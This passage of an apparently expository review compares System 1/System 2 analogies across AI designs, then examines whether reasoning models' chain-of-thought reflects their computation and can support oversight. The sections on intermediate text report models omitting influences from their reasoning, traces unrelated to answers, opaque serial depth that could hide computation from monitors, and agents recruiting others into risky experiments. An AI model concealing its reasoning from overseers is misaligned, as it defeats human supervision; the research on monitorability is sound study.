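| Two robot networks (Helix, GR00T N1) | A clock | No, it only supplies part of the fast network's input | Joint training and, in Helix, the same camera images |
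| One language model that writes more | A setting, or a habit from training | There is no separate fast process | Everything |

### SOFAI: two solvers and a controller

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020), Booch, Fabiano and colleagues drew what they called a very loose parallel between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and symbolic reasoning such as logic, search and planning. They noted that machine learning lacked some capabilities of human System 1, including common sense, and they called the two systems "metaphors and short-hands" for broad classes of information processing. The architecture that grew out of their proposal, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), nevertheless has a separate component for each system.

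Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, describe how its controller works:

1. The fast solver always answers first and reports how confident it is.
2. The controller accepts that answer unless the system has little experience of the situation, is doing worse than usual, or has a confidence below a set threshold.
3. If any of these applies, the controller estimates whether the slow solver is worth its time, and runs it only if

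(R_slow − R_fast) / (T_slow / T_left) > threshold

R is the reward the controller expects from each solver's answer, T_slow is the time the slow solver will probably take, and T_left is the time remaining. The slow solver must also be able to finish within T_left. If the system has rarely tried the slow solver in this situation, the controller picks between the two solvers at random. The controller makes only a few comparisons and is far simpler than either solver, so it meets Dennett's condition.

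Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested SOFAI on finding a path across a grid. The score drops by 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken constraint, and rises by 10 for reaching the goal. The table gives averages for one version of the fast solver, which moved at random a quarter of the time.

| | Points per journey | Time per journey |
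|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 1.3 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 70 ms |

At first the slow solver made most of the moves. As the record of past journeys grew, the fast solver took over. When the experimenters substituted a fast solver that moved at random, the controller kept relying mainly on the slow solver. Results varied widely between journeys, but the averages cover 5,000 journeys.

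SOFAI beat the slow solver working alone, so slow thinking can't always be better, and Ganapini and colleagues say they don't assume it is. The slow solver in this test shifts its attention back and forth between estimates of how good each move is, rather than reasoning symbolically. Those estimates come from Q-learning, a machine-learning method that the experimenters ran on the grid beforehand. The slow solver therefore started with information about the constraints that the fast solver had to collect by encountering them. Its early dominance may be due as much to this information as to deliberation.

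The controller does control how often each solver is used, though. When the experimenters raised its risk-aversion setting from lowest to highest, the slow solver's share of the moves rose from 22% to 34%, and broken constraints fell from 1.75 to 0.94 per journey.

Later versions keep the controller but change the solvers. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023) uses existing planning programs as its slow solvers and new programs that draw on past experience as its fast ones. *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025) uses machine learning for both, with an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one.

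### Search wrapped around a network

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, discusses AlphaGo and relates learning to System 1 and planning to System 2. AlphaGo's networks look at a Go position and estimate how likely each move is and who is winning. A search then explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

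Q is the average result the search has found after that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. This formula resembles the rule ARIADNE uses to choose between draft programs, but adds the network's probability, P. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search visited most.

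The search runs on every turn, even when only one move makes sense. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues criticise such designs because the choice between fast and slow is fixed in the code or doesn't adapt to how well the system is doing. But the search can overrule the network. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, told *Wired* that in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played a move that its network, trained on human games, had given a probability of about one in ten thousand. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the later AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 with the network alone and 5,185 with search, roughly the gap between a beginner and a champion.

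However, the search isn't an independent check on the network. It rarely explores a move in depth if the network gives it a low prior probability (P), and it also relies on the network's estimates of who is winning.

### Two robot networks at two speeds

Figure's *Helix* controls the upper body of a humanoid robot with two networks, called System 2 and System 1. System 2 has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It takes in camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command such as "pick up the desert item", and turns them into one list of numbers. System 1 has 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It takes in the latest list, also receives the images and positions directly, and outputs the movements.

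System 1 therefore sends about 25 commands for every update from System 2. If someone nudges a cup as the hand approaches, System 1 can correct the movement using its own images, but it can't respond to a changed instruction until System 2 produces a new list. System 2 never receives the proposed movements, so it can't inspect or stop them.

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also pairs a slower System 2 with a faster System 1. System 2 has 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters and runs at 10 updates a second, while System 1 runs at 120. NVIDIA calls System 2 the reasoning module, but System 1 doesn't receive a conclusion reached by deliberation. It takes its input from System 2's internal activity at the twelfth layer, before System 2 has produced any words. The designers also tried the final layer and found that the middle one was faster and made the robot succeed more often.

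Both companies trained the two networks together, although NVIDIA kept the language component of System 2 fixed. In Helix, errors in System 1's movements also adjust System 2's weights, so System 2 learns to output whatever list of numbers helps System 1 reduce those errors. Figure says the split lets engineers work on each system separately, but they can't swap in a different System 2 without training System 1 to use its output.

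*Introducing Helix 02* describes how Figure has since extended control to the legs and balance, reportedly with a "System 0" that runs 1,000 times a second and has no counterpart in Kahneman's theory. The number of systems here depends on how quickly different parts of the robot have to react. That is a good reason for a design, but it has little to do with intuition and reasoning.

### One model that writes more

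In a reasoning model, "System 2" refers to the text the model writes before its answer. People can usually set how much of this text the model writes, from none to a lot. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) points out that people shift between fast and slow thinking as the situation demands, while how much a language model reasons typically depends on its training and configuration.

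The labels fit language models so loosely that writers apply them in opposite ways. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test-Time Memory*, say that current language models "largely instantiate System 1 behavior", because they predict the next piece of text from what came before and have no built-in mechanism for planning. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text piece by piece and typically take half a second to five seconds to make a decision that a small classifier makes in 10 to 70 milliseconds. Both are right about how the models work, but they choose different labels because Wang and colleagues look for planning and Roitman looks for slowness, which are both in the second column of the table.

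### One trick question, two machines

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Suppose a SOFAI system has a small language model as its fast solver and an equation solver as its slow one. The language model answers "10 cents" with a confidence of 0.9. The controller accepts this answer because the confidence is above its threshold of 0.8, the system has handled plenty of price questions before, and its recent results are normal. The equation solver would have found the correct answer almost instantly, but it runs only when the controller calls it.

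Now suppose the confidence is only 0.6, so the controller moves on to the second comparison. The expected reward is 0.95 from the equation solver and 0.6 from the existing answer, and the solver would use 2 of the remaining 10 seconds. Dividing the gain in expected reward by the fraction of remaining time used gives (0.95 − 0.6) / 0.2 = 1.75. If the threshold is 1, the equation solver runs, and "5 cents" replaces "10 cents".

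A trick question produces a wrong answer with high confidence, so a controller that relies on confidence handles it badly. But an engineer can find the fault in the log and fix it by raising the confidence threshold or making the fast solver's confidence more realistic. SOFAI can also correct some of this automatically by rerunning old problems with the slow solver between tasks. If the slow solver would have done better, SOFAI adjusts the controller to call it more often.

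A reasoning model has no threshold to raise, because no separate component checks its answers. With reasoning switched off, it writes an answer and stops. With reasoning on, it may respond to the bat-and-ball problem by writing that the ball costs 10 cents, then that the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, then that this is more than the stated $1.10, and finally that the ball costs 5 cents. The sentence about $1.20 becomes part of the context and makes "5 cents" a more likely continuation. If the model had instead gone on to describe the price of baseball equipment, no other component would have made it check the sum.

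A correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle from a current model isn't evidence that the extra text helped, because the answer is all over the internet. A more informative test would remove the trick by keeping the total at $1.10 but stating that the bat costs exactly one dollar. The ball then costs 10 cents, but a model that has only memorised the puzzle may still output 5 cents.

### Why people expect a supervisor

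In Kahneman's account, one of System 2's main jobs is to monitor what System 1 suggests and step in when necessary. Someone who hears that a model has "System 2 reasoning" may therefore expect it to contain a checker that can reject proposed answers. SOFAI has such a checker, though it is the controller and not the slow solver. AlphaGo's search can reject the move its network ranks highest. A reasoning model, by contrast, produces every word with the same weights and the same kind of calculation. It often writes out a check, but the check is more text, and the rest of the output may not reflect it.

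Psychologists also have trouble explaining the supervisor. In *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking*, Wim De Neys (2023) asks how a person knows when to switch to slow thinking. If noticing that a problem needs deliberation takes deliberation, the slow process must already be running. If a fast process can notice it, fast thinking is more capable than is usually assumed. SOFAI avoids the problem by leaving the decision to a third component, which is in neither column of the table.

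Developers can put a supervisor outside a reasoning model in the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. This design is closer to SOFAI, except that SOFAI's controller receives the fast answer before it chooses. A reasoning model alone includes neither a supervisor nor a router, so a shop that buys one for its refund agent has no reason yet to remove its limit on large payments.

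### Where more text helps

If the System 2 label fits, slow processing should help with problems that take several steps, and it does. Halimeh and colleagues had six models count letters in words with reasoning off and then on. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, and most of the gain came from invented words, whose letter counts the models could not have memorised.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to separate the style of an answer from its length. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a careful one, and trimmed both answers to about 83 tokens. When the question is whether the speaker will do well in an interview, the intuitive answer is an immediate yes with a list of the speaker's strengths, while the careful answer is advice to prepare. They then trained small models to prefer one style or the other. The table gives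 the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B with one of their two training methods.

| Test | Trained on intuitive answers | Untrained | Trained on careful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2 | 67.6 | 60.9 |

Training on careful answers helped with arithmetic and training on intuitive ones helped with common sense, as the labels predict, though the gains in common sense were very small. The clearest common-sense result was that careful training hurt performance on StrategyQA, and even that effect almost disappeared with the other training method. Although the two sets of training answers were equally long, the models trained on intuitive answers wrote less when they had to settle on a final answer, and the models trained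 on careful ones wrote more. Intuitive answering was therefore also faster here, and the extra writing may account for some of the gain in arithmetic.

Ziabari and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of training answer in seven proportions. Accuracy changed smoothly from one end to the other, which they take as a sign that reasoning lies on a spectrum. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because average accuracy would also change smoothly if each model used one of two distinct styles on any given question and the mixture only changed how often it used each. Settling the matter would require checking whether individual answers fall into two groups or spread out between them.

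Language models have also become better at answering without written reasoning. GPT-3 gave the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) found that later ChatGPT models avoided such errors even when they were prevented from writing out any steps. A better "System 1" had made "System 2" unnecessary for these questions.

### Long answers to easy questions

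People who can see that a question is easy usually just answer it. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning models do the same. They gave 28 reasoning models 422 questions, in English and Chinese, that four small ordinary models had each answered correctly 30 times out of 30. The reasoning models wrote 13.8 times as much as the small ones, about 578 tokens against 42. The gap was largest on simple instructions in English, such as producing a three-letter word, where they wrote 82 times as much. After finding a suitable word, they tended to keep looking for others.

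Most of the larger models still got over 99% right, but some small ones did much worse, including a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters (81.5%) and Nemotron-8B (79.8%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning can undermine accuracy on easy questions. The comparison is a little unfair because they excluded every question that the ordinary models got wrong, so the reasoning models could match the ordinary ones but not beat them. About three-quarters of Nemotron's lost points came from answers in the wrong format, such as reasoning that never reached a properly marked end.

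Many of the models began answers by remarking that the question looked simple, yet in 18 of the 23 models that Zhang and colleagues could compare, these answers were longer than average. The internal activity of two DeepSeek models also contained information about difficulty. For the larger model, a simple classifier trained on that activity marked as hard 28% of the easiest problems in a mathematics test and 91% of the hardest. So these models carried a usable signal of difficulty, but it didn't control how long they thought, whereas linking the two is the sole function of SOFAI's controller.

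Developers have tried to train models to match their reasoning to a question's difficulty. A method called AdaptThink teaches a model to skip its reasoning when it can. The 7-billion-parameter version skipped it on 77% of competition mathematics problems but only 26% of Zhang and colleagues' easy questions, when it should have skipped it more often on the easy ones. Another method, AutoThink, skipped it on 93% of the easy questions, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.8%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well judge better when to stop, but calling their reasoning "System 2" doesn't guarantee that.

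### Nudges in an online shop

If System 2 corrects the biases of System 1, a model that reasons more should be harder to manipulate. Halimeh and colleagues tested this with 3,600 agents that operated a web browser in a simulated grocery shop. Each agent bought six products, choosing between two options for each. In one version of the shop, the page had already selected one of the options. In another, one carried a label for the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Without these nudges, the agents would pick the target product, the one being promoted, half the time. The table shows how often they picked it with a nudge.

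| Nudge | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had expected both changes, based on dual-process theory. They classed the preselected product as a nudge that works on automatic thinking, so more reasoning should weaken it. The satisfaction label works only on someone who takes it into account, so more reasoning should strengthen it. This is the best result for the System 1/System 2 analogy in the literature, because the theory predicted two opposite effects before the experiment.

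However, a simpler explanation without a second system would predict the same pattern. A satisfaction rating, unlike a preselected box, contains information about the product, and an agent that writes more before choosing has more opportunity to use the information on the page. It also isn't obvious that following the rating is a bias, since the agent was told only to pick the product it preferred and the rating was one of the few differences between the two.

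Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With high reasoning, the rate at which Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, no different from chance. The rate at which GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label rose from 91% to 99%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time at both settings. Someone who knew only that a model had "System 2 reasoning" could not have predicted which of these results it would produce.

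For a buyer, the source of the information matters more. Increasing a shopping agent's reasoning would give it some protection against boxes that a seller has ticked in advance, but none against an invented customer rating, which it might become slightly more likely to believe. The outdated line about a 60-day returns period in the refund agent's text file is also a false statement that looks relevant, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to rely on it.

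## Intermediate text read as a model's thoughts

Developers call the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or thinking. All these names imply that someone who reads the text learns how the model reached its answer. If so, an overseer can supervise an agent largely by reading it. Kambhampati and colleagues dispute that implication in a position paper that collects experiments, most of them from their own group at Arizona State University. Other researchers consider the text one of the better tools an overseer has.

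### What the training rewards

A developer turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model by giving it many problems whose answers a program can check. The training repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, each with some intermediate text followed by an answer.
2. The checker scores the answers, for example 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.

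In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, the credit for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

where r is the score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit. A mistaken step in a right attempt therefore becomes more likely along with the steps that helped, and so does a step that had no effect on the answer.

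*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that prominent published training recipes score mainly the answer and don't require the intermediate text to be a valid derivation of it. These recipes don't use process supervision, which scores individual steps. Accurate intermediate steps probably often help a model reach the right answer, so the training may well produce many of them. But a false step that helps the model reach the right answer gets the same reward.

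DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese in its intermediate text, and the company used extra data and filtering to reduce this in R1. This made the text easier to follow, but not necessarily a better record of what the model was doing.

### Search records from the wrong maze

No program can check pages of English in which a model writes "hmm" and "wait". In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small transformers (the usual type of language-model network) from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, a task that a program can check.

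The intermediate text came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and always takes the one with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Whenever it adds a square to the list or finishes with one, it prints the coordinates and costs. Each training example contained a maze, this record of the search, and the correct path. A checker can replay any record the model writes and find the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall. An earlier study, *Beyond A\** (2024), had found that transformers trained on such records generally beat those trained on paths alone, and credited the practice of writing out an algorithm's steps.

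Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the records, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record of a search through a different maze. The table gives the percentage of correct paths after training on 500,000 mazes.

| Training text | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct record, then path | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
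| Swapped record, then path | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record. Its text read like an orderly search of a different maze, but the path it gave afterward was usually correct for the maze it had been asked to solve.

They also tested the point about rewards directly by applying GRPO to the trained models. One model had learned from correct records of mazes with randomly scattered walls. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. In the model from the table, that share rose slightly, from 97% to 98%, so rewarding answers can evidently make the text better or worse.

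The record of another maze may help because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a longer text gives it more calculation before it has to answer, whatever the text contains. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted strings of meaningless characters, such as full stops, just before the word "Answer:". Accuracy rose by up to 12.4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but by much less in larger ones. The rival explanation is that the text stores facts and intermediate results that the model then uses. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares the two explanations and favors the second.

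An experiment in the appendix to *Beyond Semantics* also supports the view that the records' content matters. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. On mazes with long corridors, it found 78% of the paths after training on paths alone, 99% with correct records and 77% with swapped ones. They describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but the surprising benefit from irrelevant records disappeared. They warn that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems.

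### Sums that need their working

Puduppully and colleagues, including Kambhampati, ran a similar experiment on computer-generated school mathematics. One problem gives facts about the animals in a salt marsh and asks how many organs the marsh has. The generator specifies which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the model's working line by line. The models were small (124 million parameters) and trained on problems of up to 15 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

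| Training text | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Working from another problem | 81.7 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No working | 87.6 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15%. Irrelevant working was slightly worse than no working on the familiar problems, and only correct working helped on the longer ones.

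However, working can be useful without being readable. In another version of the training data, Puduppully and colleagues turned the first 30% of the sentences into a jumble of symbols and left the rest intact. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on this version got 75% right, while the model that wrote no working got 25%.

Even the model trained only on correct working sometimes reached the right answer by invalid steps. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. More than half of the invalid texts at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or grammatical mistake, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to notice errors such as a step that used the wrong quantity. The check is strict, since it rejects such a step even when the right quantity has the same value. But the trend is worrying for oversight,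 because people most want to read a model's working when the problem is harder than those it was trained on.

### Questions answered from the wrong facts

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) moved from mazes to questions in English. One asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while also employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct steps are to identify the relation in time ("during") and pick the relevant fact, a job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. Bhambri and colleagues trained some models on correct steps and others on wrong ones, always with the right answer at the end. A small Llama model trained on wrong steps cited a job at an air force college in February 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia".

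The position paper reports that training on wrong steps even outperformed training on right ones. That holds for only some of the tests:

| Model and question set | No steps | Right steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, questions about time | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, questions about time | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions about time | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
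| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, short stories | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, short stories | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The model did better with wrong steps than with right ones in three of the seven rows, and better with no steps than with right ones in five, so most of these tasks hardly needed intermediate text. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to write steps it doesn't use, but it is weaker evidence about problems that a model can solve only by writing the steps out.

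### Long text on empty grids

People also tend to take the length of the text as a sign of effort, but for one model a long text was mostly a sign of an unfamiliar problem. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) gave 100 grids with no walls to a model trained on correct records of A* maze searches. The model found a valid path on 5 of them, and on some it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. The length of its text closely followed the length of the A* search on mazes like those in its training data, but this relationship vanished on a different type of maze.

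That could still be useful to know, but the model was specialized and had never been given an empty grid. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the reasoning models that wrote at length about easy questions usually answered them correctly. Writing more doesn't reliably help larger models either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that on several competition problems, R1's accuracy rose with the length of its text up to a point and then fell.

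### Readers who cannot check the answer

Above all, Kambhampati and colleagues warn that fluent text makes people trust wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and the table leaves out the one that read a summary of R1's text.

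| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full intermediate text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the table, seeing the full text made people accept more right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones, so they judged slightly better overall. This doesn't support the position paper's claim that people who see the text become more likely to accept wrong answers than people who see the answer alone. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the smaller differences could easily be chance.

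The ratings support the worry better. When participants found the full text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted only 36%. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning strongly affected whether they accepted an answer, but it was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The most useful thing to show them was a case for and against the answer, which another model wrote afterwards and which wasn't presented as R1's thoughts.

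### Text as working storage

The case for reading the text starts from the fact that information moves through a transformer's layers in only one direction while it computes a token. To use a late layer's result as the starting point for more work, the model has to write a token and read it back on the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text.

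Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can perform between points where a person can read what it has produced. For a transformer it grows roughly as

L × (log T + log D)

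where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the size of the internal activity at each token. They calculate that Google's Gemma 3 27B can perform at most 11,662 such operations in a row, and doubling the length of the text adds only 20. A design that passes its internal activity straight back into the network, without turning it into words, could perform far longer chains out of sight.

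In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure that anyone can calculate from a model's design and training recipe before training starts. They find that it has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years and want developers to report it.

The argument shows that a model has to write something to do hard tasks, but not that people can understand what it writes, as the scrambled sums make clear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the text is readable, and their reason is that models learn to write by imitating people. They acknowledge that much heavier training on answers alone could weaken that reason.

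The maze models had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and had seen search records used only as they were in the training data, so models trained on swapped records learned from the start that the record had nothing to do with the maze. A frontier model, by contrast, has been trained on a vast amount of text in which "therefore" usually introduces something that follows from what came before. Puduppully and colleagues call direct extrapolation from their small models unwarranted. Their experiments prove that right answers and orderly text can occur without each other, but finding out how often this happens in frontier models requires testing those models.

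### Helping the model and informing the reader

*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes two roles of a model's intermediate text. The text carries the state of a calculation from one pass to the next, and people can also read it as meaningful English sentences. It can serve the model well and still inform a reader poorly, much as a knot in a handkerchief can remind its owner to buy milk without showing anyone else what it is for.

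The maze and mathematics experiments test whether the steps in the text validly lead to the answer, which is slightly different from testing whether the model followed them. A person can solve a problem by a muddled method and record that method accurately, so an invalid derivation can still be an honest record. To test whether a text reveals what influenced an answer, researchers have to know the influence in advance, usually because they introduced it themselves.

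Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the text acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both rates were lower on the harder of the two question sets.

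That last result is compatible with the working-storage argument, which predicts that models write out more of their reasoning on hard tasks. Copying a hint takes almost no computation, however hard the question is, so the model doesn't need to write it down. The argument covers long calculations, such as planning a complicated series of actions, but an agent can also go wrong through much shorter reasoning.

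Tests closer to an overseer's job have been more encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor with access to the intermediate text detected more than a monitor that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer texts were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at current scales had not noticeably reduced what a monitor could detect. These findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' low rates, because a monitor needs only one revealing passage, while a full explanation would have to include everything that mattered.

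The two camps differ most over what developers should do. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimize the text purely for accuracy, even if it stopped being language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding designs that hide long calculations. If the text is as uninformative as Kambhampati and colleagues think, keeping it readable sacrifices some accuracy. If it is more informative than that and developers let it become unreadable, overseers would lose a source of warnings that they may not be able to replace.

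### What an overseer can rest on the text

Suppose the refund agent's intermediate text includes a plan to send a customer's £900 to a different account. The shop should stop the payment and investigate, even though the agent might never have carried out the plan. Investigators already use such text this way. Puduppully and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the raw text of a large group of interacting agents and reported that some had recruited others into risky experiments. An investigator can check such a claim against the agents' messages and actions.

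The shop can conclude much less from a harmless text. Even if the text contains only the order date, the policy and a correct sum, the shop can't conclude that the customer's flattery had no effect. The shop may also be reading only a summary, which is what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show their customers. And if the text cites the note about a 60-day returns period, the note is a likely cause, but the shop has to delete it and run the case again to find out whether it made the difference.

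Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the answer itself, which for a refund means comparing the amount and date with the order record. They exempt tool calls from their objection because an instruction to another program has to mean something outside the model. For example, the shop's bank will act on "Pay £900 to this account" whatever the model wrote beforehand.

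## Memory, planning and reflection in language-model agents

A tool call is one event in a loop that the scaffold may run many times before it closes a case. Most of the components that designers call memory, planner or reflection run within this loop.

### One step of the refund agent

A customer writes that a £60 kettle never arrived. The scaffold then does the following:

1. It fills in a template. The prompt contains the Planner's instructions, the returns policy, the agent's text file, the order record, the customer's message, and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes.
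2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns some intermediate text followed by a request, `track_parcel("PX4471")`.
3. It checks the request. If no tool has that name, or the argument has the wrong form, it puts an error message in the next prompt. Otherwise it runs the tool, and the carrier's system returns "Delivered 3 March, left with neighbour".
4. It stores the result. It adds the request and the carrier's answer to the text for the next call and writes both to a log for staff. It also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the case so far from which it can resume after a crash.
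5. It applies a rule about what comes next. If the model requested a tool, the scaffold calls the model again. If the model proposed a payment, the scaffold calls the Critic. If the model wrote a reply to the customer, the scaffold sends it and ends the case.

The model's output selects the tool, but scaffold code determines whether the tool runs and whether another call follows. If the shop sets a limit of ten calls, the case goes to a staff member after the tenth, whatever the model has written.

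### Four stores that all pass for memory

"Memory" could mean any of four stores in this agent. Fan and Lan find the same confusion in agents generally. An engineer can tell the stores apart by working out what deleting each one in the middle of the case would change.

| Store | Effect of deleting it mid-case |
|---|---|
| Current context | The next call lacks the tracking result, so the model probably requests it again |
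| Checkpoint | None, unless the server crashes, in which case the agent starts again |
| Log | None for the customer, but staff can't find out what happened |
| Text file | Later prompts lack its notes, in this case and all others |

Only the context and the text file normally affect what the model writes, so a complete log doesn't help the agent remember this customer's complaint a month later.

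An agent may also have a good memory store and use it badly. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) distinguish having a component from using it well, and propose a test for each component. To test memory, an experimenter plants a fact that contradicts a later input and records whether the agent points out the contradiction unprompted. The refund agent would have failed such a test, since neither call flagged the outdated note about the returns period. Upreti and colleagues leave building the benchmark to future work, so nobody yet knows how well its scores would predict failures in use.

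### Plans in text and plans in code

The word "planner" covers at least as much variety. In what Upreti and colleagues call implicit planning, the model picks one step at a time, as the refund agent does with the kettle. ReAct, an influential 2022 design in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions, also works this way. In explicit planning, the system produces a plan of several steps and then carries it out.

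Even an explicit plan may be only text. The model might write that it will track the parcel, ask for a review and then pay. If the scaffold just copies this list into the next prompt, the model may follow it, skip a step or write a new list. The shop can instead put the steps in a graph that the scaffold enforces, which is how LangGraph, a software framework for agents, represents a run. If the graph has no link from tracking to payment, the model cannot trigger a payment before the review, whatever it writes.

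The graph guarantees the order of the steps, but a programmer has to think of the steps in advance. If nobody included a step for asking the customer to check with the neighbour, the agent can't ask. The plan libraries of BDI agents had the same limitation.

Upreti and colleagues would test planning by making the tools return different errors. If the carrier's system reports that no such parcel exists, the agent should check the number. If the system is down, it should try again later. An agent that repeats its call in both cases isn't revising its plan, even if its Planner writes excellent plans.

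### Reflection as a note for next time

*Reflexion* (2023) introduced the best-known design with a reflection component. The agent attempts a task and receives feedback from its environment, such as success or failure. The model then writes a short text about what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt, without changing the model's weights. After 12 rounds on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game, Reflexion agents beat strong alternatives by 22 percentage points. They also did better at answering questions and writing programs.

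A version in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) shows how mechanical this process is. An evaluator scores the run after each action. When the score is zero, the model writes a new plan and the scaffold adds it to a list of at most three. To make room for a fourth, the scaffold drops the oldest plan, even if it was the most useful.

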